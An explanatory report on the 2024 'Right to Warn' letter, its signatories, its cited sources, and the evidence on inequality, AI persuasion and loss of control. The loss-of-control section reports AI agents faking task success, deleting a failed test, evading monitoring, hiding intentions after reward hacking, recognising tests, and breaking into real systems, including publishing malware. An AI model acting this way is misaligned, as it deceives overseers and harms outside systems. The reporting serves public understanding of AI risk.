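# The risks named in the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter and what its signatories feared

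## What the letter said about risk, and who signed it

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June 2024. They named several risks from advanced AI, the gravest being human extinction, and asked AI companies to let their staff speak about such risks without punishment. The letter lists the risks in one sentence, and most of the rest is about who may discuss them and with whom.

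### The setting in May 2024

OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI is often defined as an AI system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, though OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* used a looser definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". OpenAI expected progress to continue beyond AGI towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task, and in 2023 it announced a team called Superalignment to prepare. Alignment is making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, including when nobody is checking. *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (Salib, 2024) described the team's job more bluntly as making sure the company's products "did not destroy humanity".

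The team's two leaders, OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, left in mid-May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded the team and gave its roughly 25 members other work, according to Fortune (2024).

In the same week, Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox (2024), published the terms that OpenAI set for departing employees. They had to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from criticising the company. In a passage that Willison (2024) reproduced, Piper wrote that even acknowledging the agreement existed violated it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned and that was often most of their total pay. OpenAI had used such agreements since at least 2019. The agreements became public because Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had just left, refused to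 sign and gave Piper the details.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had "never clawed back anyone's vested equity". Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* set that reply beside Piper's reporting. Altman conceded that the exit documents had contained a cancellation clause, and added "i did not know this was happening and i should have". But Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a 2025 court filing that Altman had "directly lied to employees about the extent of his knowledge and involvement" in company practices, according to Fortune (2025). Markov was an interested party, since he by then worked for a competitor, Anthropic, and the filing was part of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

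On 23 May OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel any vested equity and released most of them from their non-disparagement terms, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The open letter followed twelve days later. Kokotajlo had refused to sign the non-disparagement terms before OpenAI made that promise, when his equity was still at stake.

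### The signatories and endorsers

By TIME's count, eleven of the thirteen signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI, and two at Google DeepMind. Seven signed by name. Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had left OpenAI. Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, formerly of Anthropic, still worked there. Four current and two former OpenAI employees signed anonymously.

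So nobody then employed at OpenAI signed by name, which fits the signatories' statement that some of them "reasonably fear various forms of retaliation". Without names, readers cannot tell what the four insiders worked on or how close they were to the systems that worried them. The thirteen signatories are also not a representative sample of opinion at either company, because they chose to sign.

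The senior academics Yoshua Bengio (University of Montreal), Geoffrey Hinton (University of Toronto) and Stuart Russell (University of California, Berkeley) endorsed the letter without signing it. Their endorsements added scientific standing but not inside knowledge of OpenAI's unreleased work, which is the letter's subject.

### The sentence about risk

The signatories described a range of risks. At one end was "the further entrenchment of existing inequalities", and "manipulation and misinformation" came next. At the other end was people losing control of AI systems that act autonomously, "potentially resulting in human extinction".

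These are very different kinds of claim. "Further entrenchment" implies that inequality already exists and that AI would make it harder to undo. "Manipulation and misinformation" could refer to the actions of a person using an AI system or of the system acting on its own. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems that act on their own. The word "potentially" indicates that this might not end in extinction. Losing control could lead to a catastrophe, meaning very large harm to humanity, without killing everyone, and people could in principle regain control.

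The signatories gave no probabilities, so all thirteen could have signed the letter even if they disagreed widely about the odds. Kokotajlo's own estimate soon became public: he put the chance that AI destroys or catastrophically harms humanity, which people in the field call "p(doom)", at 70 percent. The signatories also didn't say when or how any of the harms would come about, or cite a single incident at either company.

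The surrounding text is also milder than the word "extinction" might suggest. The signatories began by saying they believed in AI's "unprecedented benefits", and right after the references they wrote that they were "hopeful that these risks can be adequately mitigated", given guidance from scientists, policymakers and the public. They saw the companies' incentives as the obstacle. They did not ask anyone to stop or slow the development of AI.

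### What the nine references support

The signatories appealed to authority rather than arguing that the risks were real. They wrote that AI companies "have acknowledged these risks", as have governments across the world and other AI experts. A copy of the letter archived on 5 June 2024 includes nine references, three for each group, with the passages the signatories had in mind.

The signatories quoted OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) and a Google DeepMind text. The Google DeepMind text closely follows, though not word for word, Shevlane's *An early warning system for novel AI risks* (2023), published on the company's website. The signatories also quoted the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Trump has since rescinded; the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023); and *The Bletchley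 Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which 28 countries and the European Union made at Bletchley Park and the UK government published.

The expert group is more mixed. It begins with a statement by more than 250 members of FAccT, the academic Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023), listed next, is a letter to members of Congress from Encode Justice, a youth movement, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. The last is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that calls for making "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority.

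The table covers only the words that the signatories quoted, leaving aside the rest of each document.

| Source | Inequality | Manipulation and misinformation | Loss of control or extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No; only "societal disruption" | No; only "misuse" | Partly: accidents, "existential" risks |
| Anthropic | Partly: jobs, power structures, bias | Partly: "dishonesty" | Control: AI with goals that conflict with ours |
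| Shevlane, Google DeepMind | No | Yes | Partly: harmful acts that nobody intended |
| Biden administration | Yes | Yes | No |
| UK government, Institute paper | Yes: power in few hands | Yes | No |
| UK government, Bletchley Declaration | No | No | Catastrophic harm, cause unstated |
| FAccT | Yes | Yes | No |
| Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute | Yes | Yes | No; only "larger-scale risks" |
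| Center for AI Safety | No | No | Extinction, cause unstated |

The quoted passages support the risks of inequality and misinformation well. Support for the risk of extinction comes mainly from one sentence by the Center for AI Safety and, to a lesser extent, from OpenAI's use of the word "existential". The signatories warned that losing control of AI could lead to human extinction, but no quoted passage describes that whole sequence.

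The claim is weakest on governments. None of the three quoted passages mentions extinction or control, though the full documents are closer to the signatories' view. At Bletchley the governments wrote of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and said that catastrophic harm could result, "either deliberate or unintentional", but their declaration does not mention extinction. In its Institute paper the UK government reported that "some experts" feared humanity could lose control of advanced systems, with "potentially catastrophic and permanent consequences". The government was relaying other people's worry, and the paper's foreword calls some of the risks "contentious and polarising". But it took the worry seriously enough to plan tests for it, and defined the danger as a point where "human overseers are no longer capable of effectively constraining the system's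 behaviour". The Biden administration included the evasion of human control through deception among its examples of dangerous capabilities, but did not mention extinction in its order's statement of purpose, principles or definitions.

The signatories often left out the words that would have supported them most. They cut the governments' mention of disinformation from the Bletchley quotation. They quoted the Biden administration's executive order, but not its statement that irresponsibly deployed AI systems had "reproduced and intensified existing inequities", which is almost the signatories' own phrase. They also ended their quotation from Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute just before the warning that "we may struggle to control it altogether, with potentially existential consequences". That warning is the closest any of the nine documents comes to describing the full chain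 from lost control to extinction.

The letter's edited quotation from OpenAI, by contrast, makes the original sound stronger. The signatories joined two passages that stand many paragraphs apart. In the first, OpenAI listed misuse, drastic accidents and societal disruption. In the second, it noted that some people think the risks of AGI and its successors are fictitious, and promised to "operate as if these risks are existential". Together, the passages read as though OpenAI had called every item on the list existential, when it had only promised caution under uncertainty. Still, the same post said that "a misaligned superintelligent AGI could cause grievous harm to the world", so the signatories did not misrepresent OpenAI's general position. OpenAI's later *How we think about safety and alignment* is more explicit, listing both growing inequality and AI that might "undermine human control".

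The other two companies also hedged, treating the danger as a possibility worth preparing for without forecasting it. The signatories quote Google DeepMind as calling dangerous capabilities "plausible", but the phrase in Shevlane's post is "plausible (though uncertain)". Anthropic allowed for an optimistic scenario in which existing safety methods are already largely sufficient.

The best evidence that company leaders took extinction seriously is the Center for AI Safety's sentence on the risk, which the letter wrongly lists under "other AI experts". Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had all signed it a year earlier. It is weaker as independent expert support, because Bengio, Hinton and Russell also signed it and then endorsed the letter that cites it.

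Companies, governments and outside experts had each acknowledged some of the serious risks the letter listed, so its claim that they had acknowledged "these risks" is loosely true. If "these risks" means all of them, including extinction, the claim is wrong about the governments.

### The argument the risks serve

The signatories used the risks to support an argument about information. They wrote that AI companies hold "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how likely different harms are. The companies had only weak duties to share some of this with governments, and none to share it with the public. TIME pointed out that even the Biden order, which required companies to report their safety testing plans to the Department of Commerce, did not require anyone to publish them.

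The signatories also did not expect companies to volunteer the rest, because of their "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". They added that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would not change this. They named no company there, but OpenAI had advertised two such structures, a cap on investors' returns and a controlling non-profit that could override commercial interests.

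That leaves employees, whom the law did little to protect. Ordinary whistleblower protection covers reports of illegal activity, but many of the feared harms broke no law. In a hypothetical from Bullock and Arnold's *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025), a company's own tests show that its new model can, with some coaxing, plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company releases the model anyway, with safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around, and publicly misdescribes the test results. It is unclear whether any of this is illegal, so an employee who was fired for reporting it confidentially to a government agency might have no legal remedy.

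The signatories therefore asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risks and to set up a way to raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body. They also asked companies to support a culture of open criticism, as long as trade secrets are protected, and not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential risk information after other channels have failed.

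A modest chance of a grave harm that outsiders cannot see coming would be enough to support the letter's case, even if extinction is unlikely. The case works about as well for a cyberattack as for the end of humanity. But it also requires insiders to know something about the risks that the public does not, and the letter gives little evidence that they do. All nine references are public documents, and the signatories disclosed no test result, internal forecast or overruled objection. They explained that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns". That explanation is coherent, but it leaves the reader to take the inside knowledge on trust. OpenAI's concession in May did not remove the confidentiality problem, since it dealt with criticism of the company and not with its secrets.

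The legal remedy proposed after the letter is also poorly matched to the gravest risk. In 2025 a bipartisan group of senators introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act, partly in response to the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements. The bill would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, even where no one has broken a law. Bullock and Arnold, who support the bill, think it probably would not cover fears of "highly speculative future harms". It would protect an employee who reported a worrying test result, but probably not one who simply believed that the company was on course to lose control of its systems.

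## How each named risk would come about, and what has been observed

The letter did not explain how its three risks would come about, so the explanations come from economists, experimenters and the signatories' later statements. The evidence is uneven, and there is far more of it now than in June 2024, especially on loss of control.

### Entrenched inequality

When a firm buys an AI system to do work it used to pay people for, the money that went on wages goes partly to the AI's supplier and partly to the firm's owners, unless competition forces the firm to pass the saving on to customers. Far fewer people own large shareholdings than earn a wage, so the gap between rich and poor widens. The remaining workers also lose bargaining power, because a threat to quit means little when a machine can do their jobs.

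Inequality could then become entrenched, because owners can spend their new wealth on lobbying and campaigns, and a government that depends less on wage earners for taxes and labour has less reason to listen to them. People who lose income this way would also lose the usual means of winning it back. This outcome is not inevitable, since cheaper services can raise demand and create other jobs, as happened in earlier waves of automation.

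In the third quarter of 2026, employee pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of US gross domestic income, the total income from production in the country. That put 2026 on course to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929, according to *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026).

This figure cannot show that AI caused the fall, although the theory predicts one. The share was slowly falling decades before chatbots existed, and economists have variously blamed globalisation, weaker unions and the market power of large firms. The AI boom can also lower the share without AI replacing any workers. Chip makers' profits and the depreciation of data centre equipment both count towards gross domestic income, so they make wages a smaller part of the total. Isolating the effect of replacement would require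 comparing similar firms or occupations that adopted AI at different rates.

Call centres are a closer test, because chatbots do much the same work. Revelio Labs (2026), a workforce data firm, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that employment was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of chatbots. In the middle-income countries the firm studied, half the workers who moved on went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

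But the headline figure shows only a coincidence in time. Self-service apps or a correction after earlier over-hiring could produce the same curve. Meanwhile, the Philippine industry association said that its contact centre and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, as The Straits Times reported in *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026). Offshoring could explain both the losses in rich countries and the Philippine gains, though not a fall in the global total.

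The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired, was similarly cautious. It found no effect on overall employment so far, but some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. The idea that owners will turn AI income into lasting political power remains a prediction.

Biased automated decisions can increase inequality even without job losses. *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) had five models score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned names signalling sex and race. Among equally qualified candidates, the models scored women higher and Black men lower. The researchers estimated that this could shift the chance of being hired by one to three percentage points. Because the names were assigned at random, the bias is hard to dispute, but the models are now old and no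 real employer acted on the scores. Human recruiters are biased too, but AI poses a particular danger because many employers may use the same model, which would put the same applicant at a disadvantage with all of them.

### Manipulation and misinformation

Persuading people one at a time used to require canvassers, writers or actors. An AI system can produce thousands of versions of a message for almost nothing, and a chatbot can answer each person's objections. To damage an election, these messages have to reach people, change their beliefs and then change their votes. Researchers have measured the effect on beliefs far better in experiments than in real campaigns.

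*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments. Its three studies involved 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after talking with a model instructed to persuade them. The researchers compared the results with those of a control group.

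Chatting with a model was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than reading a short message, depending on the model. Between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of chatting remained a month later. The most persuasive set-up moved opinion by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 points among people who were initially opposed.

The researchers also tested what makes a model persuasive. Contrary to a common fear, tailoring the argument to the individual did comparatively little, as did using a larger model. Extra training for persuasion raised persuasiveness by up to 51 percent, and better instructions by up to 27 percent, mainly because the models made more factual claims. The researchers checked 466,769 of these claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. In the most persuasive set-up, nearly 30 percent of the claims were inaccurate.

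These are large effects by the standards of political persuasion. But the participants had agreed to talk about politics with a chatbot, which most voters will not do, and no rival chatbot was arguing the other side. The experiments measured stated opinions, not votes.

Campaigns have mostly used AI for advertisements. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (Nieman Lab, 2026, citing Poynter) puts the total for the November 2026 US midterms at over 3,000 times the 2024 figure. The multiple is so high partly because 2024 spending was low, at an implied total of about $60,000. Republican-affiliated groups placed about 90 percent of the ads.

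By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI. More than 70 percent did not disclose the use of AI, according to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026). Some used AI only in place of stock footage, while others were deepfakes, including a fabricated monologue by a Texas Senate candidate.

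Voters were exposed to undisclosed AI material, some of it deceptive, but whether it changed any votes is unknown. Spending totals don't measure that effect, and the results of experiments on conversation do not carry over to a video that a viewer may skip. To measure it, researchers would need something like a random allocation of ads across comparable districts. Before the midterms, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* made a similar distinction. It said that AI content could change beliefs in experiments, but that its documented use for manipulation in the real world was not yet widespread.

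### Loss of control

In testimony to a Senate subcommittee, William Saunders, one of the signatories, traced the problem to how AI systems are trained (*Written Testimony of William Saunders*, 2024). Human supervisors reward the systems "when they appear to be doing the right thing", which usually means they are doing it. When the two differ, training favours the appearance, and the system may end up pursuing something its makers never intended. Saunders feared systems that could manipulate their supervisors or "hide misbehavior until deployed". Such a system would pass its tests, and training could not correct its faults because supervisors would not see them.

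If a company then gave the system wide access to computers, money or research, the system could do damage before people noticed. To cause extinction, it would also have to pursue a goal incompatible with human survival and withstand attempts to shut it down.

**In ordinary use, AI agents have made their work look right when it wasn't.** *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents. The agents badly misrepresented their success in about 2 percent of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2 percent. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then reported the conversion as complete. Others falsely claimed approval from a reviewing agent. These agents were cutting corners on their assigned tasks rather than pursuing an agenda of their own.

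**Learning a different goal**

The clearest experimental demonstration is an Anthropic study from November 2025, which IBTimes UK covered in *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*. Researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in real coding environments from Claude's development. As it learned to cheat, the model also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, though no one had trained it to do these things. This supports the worry that rewarding a model for appearing to succeed can lead to more than cheating. But the researchers had deliberately made cheating likely, so the study doesn't show how often normal training has this result.

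**Hidden misalignment has been partly observed and is hard to rule out.** In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo said that a capable AI system that ended up misaligned might realise this and conceal it "until they don't need to conceal it anymore". Developers cannot simply test for such misalignment, since a system that hides it well looks the same as a safe one.

Models increasingly recognise tests. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cited figures that Anthropic obtained with tools that inspect a model's internal activity. Awareness of being in a test appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, and in between 32 and 36 percent for three earlier models. As cheema pointed out, Anthropic gave little indication of whether that awareness made behaviour better or worse.

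*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study for OpenAI, found that all six models tested made safe choices less often in tests than in comparable real use. This is the opposite of what one might expect if models can tell when they are being tested. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Correct and incorrect explanations of the test's purpose, however, had large and opposite effects on the results. Much of the gap may therefore come from misunderstanding rather than deception. That is mildly reassuring about these models, but the gap also means that developers' safety tests are a poor guide to behaviour outside them.

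**Harm to real systems** was observed several times in 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in one of its evaluations had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had described another escape by the same unreleased model earlier that week. In a fuller account in August, OpenAI said the agents had also entered other outside systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June, and responders traced the activity to agents communicating through an improvised message board. Staff on call misjudged what the alert meant and decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.

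Anthropic then searched its own records. On 30 July it disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, and it later found a fourth. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) also reported. At first Anthropic regarded the cases as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. It said so in a letter to Congress that it later walked back, according to Nathan Calvin's list of criticisms in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

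By September the company had changed its mind. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic reran the episode from various points while making it clearer that the internet was real, and the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same outputs without the history, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic called this "biased reasoning", meaning that the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

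The other cases were less sinister but still worrying. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company, assumed that the exercise covered it, and deleted some of its records. A later correction may not undo that kind of harm. An internal research model stopped when it recognised that its target was real, but it continued the attack on most reruns.

Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no attempts to evade oversight and no coordination between its agents. This matters for the letter's claim because it distinguishes recklessness from rebellion. Pre-release audits had given no warning, and new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case because they too accepted its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Newer monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. In a replica of the scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful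 action about 80 percent of the time and two newer models about 30 percent. These rates are difficult to interpret because all the models really were in a simulation this time.

A wider search found milder cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that exploited a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form and got around access restrictions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. One model sent an invented tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic judged the real-world impact "minimal" and switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations. The company did not say how many incidents it had found or how many transcripts it had reviewed (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*), so outsiders cannot calculate a rate.

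**Losing the ability to stop the system (inferred).** None of these incidents went that far. OpenAI's staff could have ended the evaluation, and Anthropic could have halted the exercises its models were working on alone. The nearest thing to a warning about this step came earlier in the year from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities. METR (2026) judged that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without the company's permission. That judgement is not a report of an actual rogue deployment.

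In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden capabilities, and might recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

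METR's reviewers agreed with the rating but not with much of the reasoning. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and drew only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions.

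If the risk is low only because models have limited capabilities, it may not stay low as they improve. In February, before the summer's incidents, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for a full loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. The final step to extinction rests on an argument about systems that do not yet exist, and no experiment has tested it.

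### How the risks interact

The signatories listed the three risks separately, but each can worsen the others. The owners of AI systems can use their wealth from AI to pay for persuasion that weakens the rules that would limit their power or make them test their systems. An AI system that escaped control could also persuade people not to shut it down.

Kokotajlo says in Rodriguez and Cox that it would be better if AI companies automated other people's work first and "saved their own job for last", but sees them doing the opposite. Automating AI research speeds up the next generation of systems while leaving less time to find hidden faults. It also widens the gap between what a few companies can do and what the public knows about. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on far more access than the October review. It agreed that catastrophic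 risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

A perfectly obedient AI system would remove the danger of loss of control, but it would also give its owner a workforce that never refuses an order. Rulers and executives have always needed the cooperation of large numbers of people, which has limited their power. Kokotajlo fears "giant armies of supergeniuses controlled by a few CEOs", or by a president, and thinks superintelligence would be as effective in domestic political struggles as in anything else. His team therefore proposes spreading AI widely and making research transparent, as well as slowing development.

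Spreading AI widely has its own risks, as the Hugging Face break-in illustrates. The company's response team first tried to use a leading lab's model for defense, but the model's guardrails against cyber misuse got in the way, Fortune reported. The team then switched to an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Although Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that every defender needs broad access to AI, the same access would help attackers just as much.

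## What the signatories feared, and Kokotajlo's 70 percent

The 70 percent estimate that came to be associated with the letter is Kokotajlo's alone. Other signatories who publicly explained why they signed gave quite different reasons, and one had nothing to warn about.

### Different reasons for signing

William Saunders told TIME that he joined OpenAI in 2021 hoping it would think hard about how much power people keep once a machine can do their work, and whether democracy is possible in such a society. These political concerns would apply even if every AI system worked as intended.

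By September 2024, Saunders's concerns were more technical. He told the Senate subcommittee that someone could plausibly build AGI "in as little as three years". He feared systems that carry out cyberattacks on their own or help people create new biological weapons. As evidence of the biological risk, he cited o1, a model OpenAI had announced days earlier, which could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. Helping a novice invent a new threat is much harder, and Saunders presented o1's ability only as a first step.

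He also feared theft, and he had seen the problem himself. For long periods, he said, security flaws at OpenAI would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. This is the closest any of the signatories' statements about their fears comes to the "non-public information" that the letter invoked, but it concerns ordinary computer security and is little evidence about the odds of extinction.

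Several other signatories posted their reasons online, and Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced some of the posts in *OpenAI #8*. Jacob Hilton wrote that the issues were not "specific to any one flavor of risk or harm". His example was OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's written procedure for assessing dangerous capabilities. Hilton thought it was well drafted, but worried that commercial pressure would leave the staff who apply it too little time, and that those staff could complain only to the company. Daniel Ziegler, like Saunders, argued that the letter was meant to create a reporting procedure that people would really use.

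Neel Nanda thought AGI could pose an existential threat, but wrote that he had nothing to warn about at Google DeepMind or Anthropic at the time. He signed partly to show that the letter was not only about OpenAI. His signature therefore reflects his judgement about what AI companies owe the public and is not evidence of a hidden danger at either of his employers.

Kokotajlo's statement that day was more moderate than his estimate. He wrote that the systems could be "destabilizing in the short term and catastrophic in the long term" if people were not careful. He granted that reasonable people could disagree about whether AGI would come soon, but argued that preparing so little was foolish either way.

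### What the 70 percent covers

The 70 percent figure reached the public through a New York Times report, which the NZ Herald reprinted. It was Kokotajlo's estimate of the chance that advanced AI would "destroy or catastrophically harm humanity". Later in 2024, on the Undark podcast episode *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?*, he gave separate estimates for the two outcomes, putting the chance that AI kills everyone at about 20 percent and the chance of "some sort of catastrophe" at about 70 percent. So in most of the catastrophes he had in mind, at least some people survive. He gave no deadline for either figure.

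People often lose this distinction when they repeat his estimate. The published description of Kokotajlo's July 2026 interview on a popular podcast, The Diary Of CEO's *OpenAI Whistleblower FINALLY Speaks* (2026), contains three versions of it. In the title, AI has a 70 percent chance of "going horribly wrong". In the opening paragraph, he believes there is a 70 percent chance that it "leads to human extinction". Further down, he puts "the odds of catastrophe" as high as 70 percent. The extinction version is more than three times the figure he gave Undark, while the other two are compatible with it.

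Careless editing is part of the problem, but Kokotajlo has also been vague about which survivable outcomes the 70 percent includes. He told Undark that if AI systems with their own plans for the world took control, the result might not be that bad, depending on the plans. In August 2026 he ranked the dangers of superintelligence for a podcast by Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. He put loss of control first, then concentration of power, a third world war, job losses, and terrorists with weapons such as bioweapons. Most people would surely consider a permanent dictatorship run with obedient AI a catastrophe, but it is unclear whether the 70 percent includes it.

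### Why he thinks it so likely

Kokotajlo gave the Undark figures loosely ("I don't know, 20 percent chance") and supported them with an argument rather than a calculation. The argument centres on a mismatch between two speeds.

The first is the speed of AI development. He expected AI systems to become good research engineers within a few years. They would initially lack "research taste", the ability to choose experiments worth running and interpret them correctly. Once companies had trained them to have it, AI could do all of AI research, at least ten times faster than people did in 2024. He thought getting from an automated engineer to superintelligence would probably take less than a year.

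The second is the speed at which people learn to understand these systems. Developers train a neural network until it scores well, rather than writing it line by line, and they don't know how it achieves those scores. Kokotajlo guessed that the field studying the inner workings of these networks needed about ten more years at its 2024 pace. At the time, his median date for AGI was the end of 2027. If both guesses were right, AGI would probably arrive some seven years before anyone could reliably check its goals.

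He compared AI with humans to explain how this could lead to extinction. People have driven many species extinct, almost always as a side effect of pursuing something else. A powerful enough AI system could likewise kill people without hating them, if it were indifferent to whether they lived.

In July 2026, shortly after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Luisa Rodriguez put to Kokotajlo the objection that companies will fix each failure as it appears. Apart from the danger of failures that a system hides, he told Rodriguez and Cox that methods would change many times on the way to superintelligence, and that developers might have to stop and redo a training run several times. Safety could also unavoidably take extra time, much as a safe car has to cost more than one without seat belts. He thought that building an aligned superintelligence at maximum speed was probably impossible.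 Human researchers alone might need more than a decade, but a few years could be enough with help from a huge number of trustworthy AI researchers.

He said, "No, we are not going to solve these problems in time." He thought that, under current conditions, AI systems would more likely than not turn against people.

His fear of concentrated power would remain even if alignment were solved. In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, the career advice organization that produces Rodriguez's podcast, he said that a handful of companies might each run a million copies of their few best models, so that about ten minds would "decide almost everything".

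This is a coherent case for taking the danger seriously, but it does not establish a figure of 70 percent. Someone could accept every step and still say 40 percent, because they expect governments to intervene after a frightening accident or think moderately well-aligned systems would be good enough. The argument also depends heavily on how soon AGI arrives. Kokotajlo told Undark that if AGI were 15 years away, it would be too early to really regulate it.

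### How his timeline moved

The New York Times reported in 2024 that Kokotajlo had once predicted AGI for 2050 but moved his prediction to 2027 after seeing how quickly AI was improving. AI Futures Project, the forecasting group he founded after leaving OpenAI, gives a fuller record in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The last two rows of the table come from later interviews and updates.

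| Date of forecast | Median | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | AGI |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | AGI |
| November 2020 | 2030 | "Point of no return" |
| August 2021 | 2029 | AGI |
| December 2022 to January 2025 | 2027 | AGI |
| February 2025 | 2028 | AGI |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | AGI |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | AGI |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Automated coding |
| July 2026 | End of 2028 | Full automation of AI research |

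The two earliest medians are rough estimates, because the group inferred them from the probability he gave for AGI by 2040. AGI here has a stricter meaning than usual, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Most of the change in Kokotajlo's forecast came before he worked at OpenAI. In 2020 he moved his date from about 2050 to about 2030. His median was 2029 when he joined in 2022 and 2027 by the end of that year, so whatever he saw inside the company moved it by only about two years. This makes his forecast easier for outsiders to assess, but it also weakens any suggestion that he knew of a secret breakthrough.

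In April 2025 Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems automate AI research in 2027 and rapidly produce superintelligence. In one ending, the AI systems kill all humans by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the scenario a "work of fiction". Kokotajlo still considered 2027 the single most likely year, but his median had already moved to 2028, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on co-author Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. The median was later because his forecast had a long tail of later dates. Many readers nonetheless took 2027 as the group's prediction.

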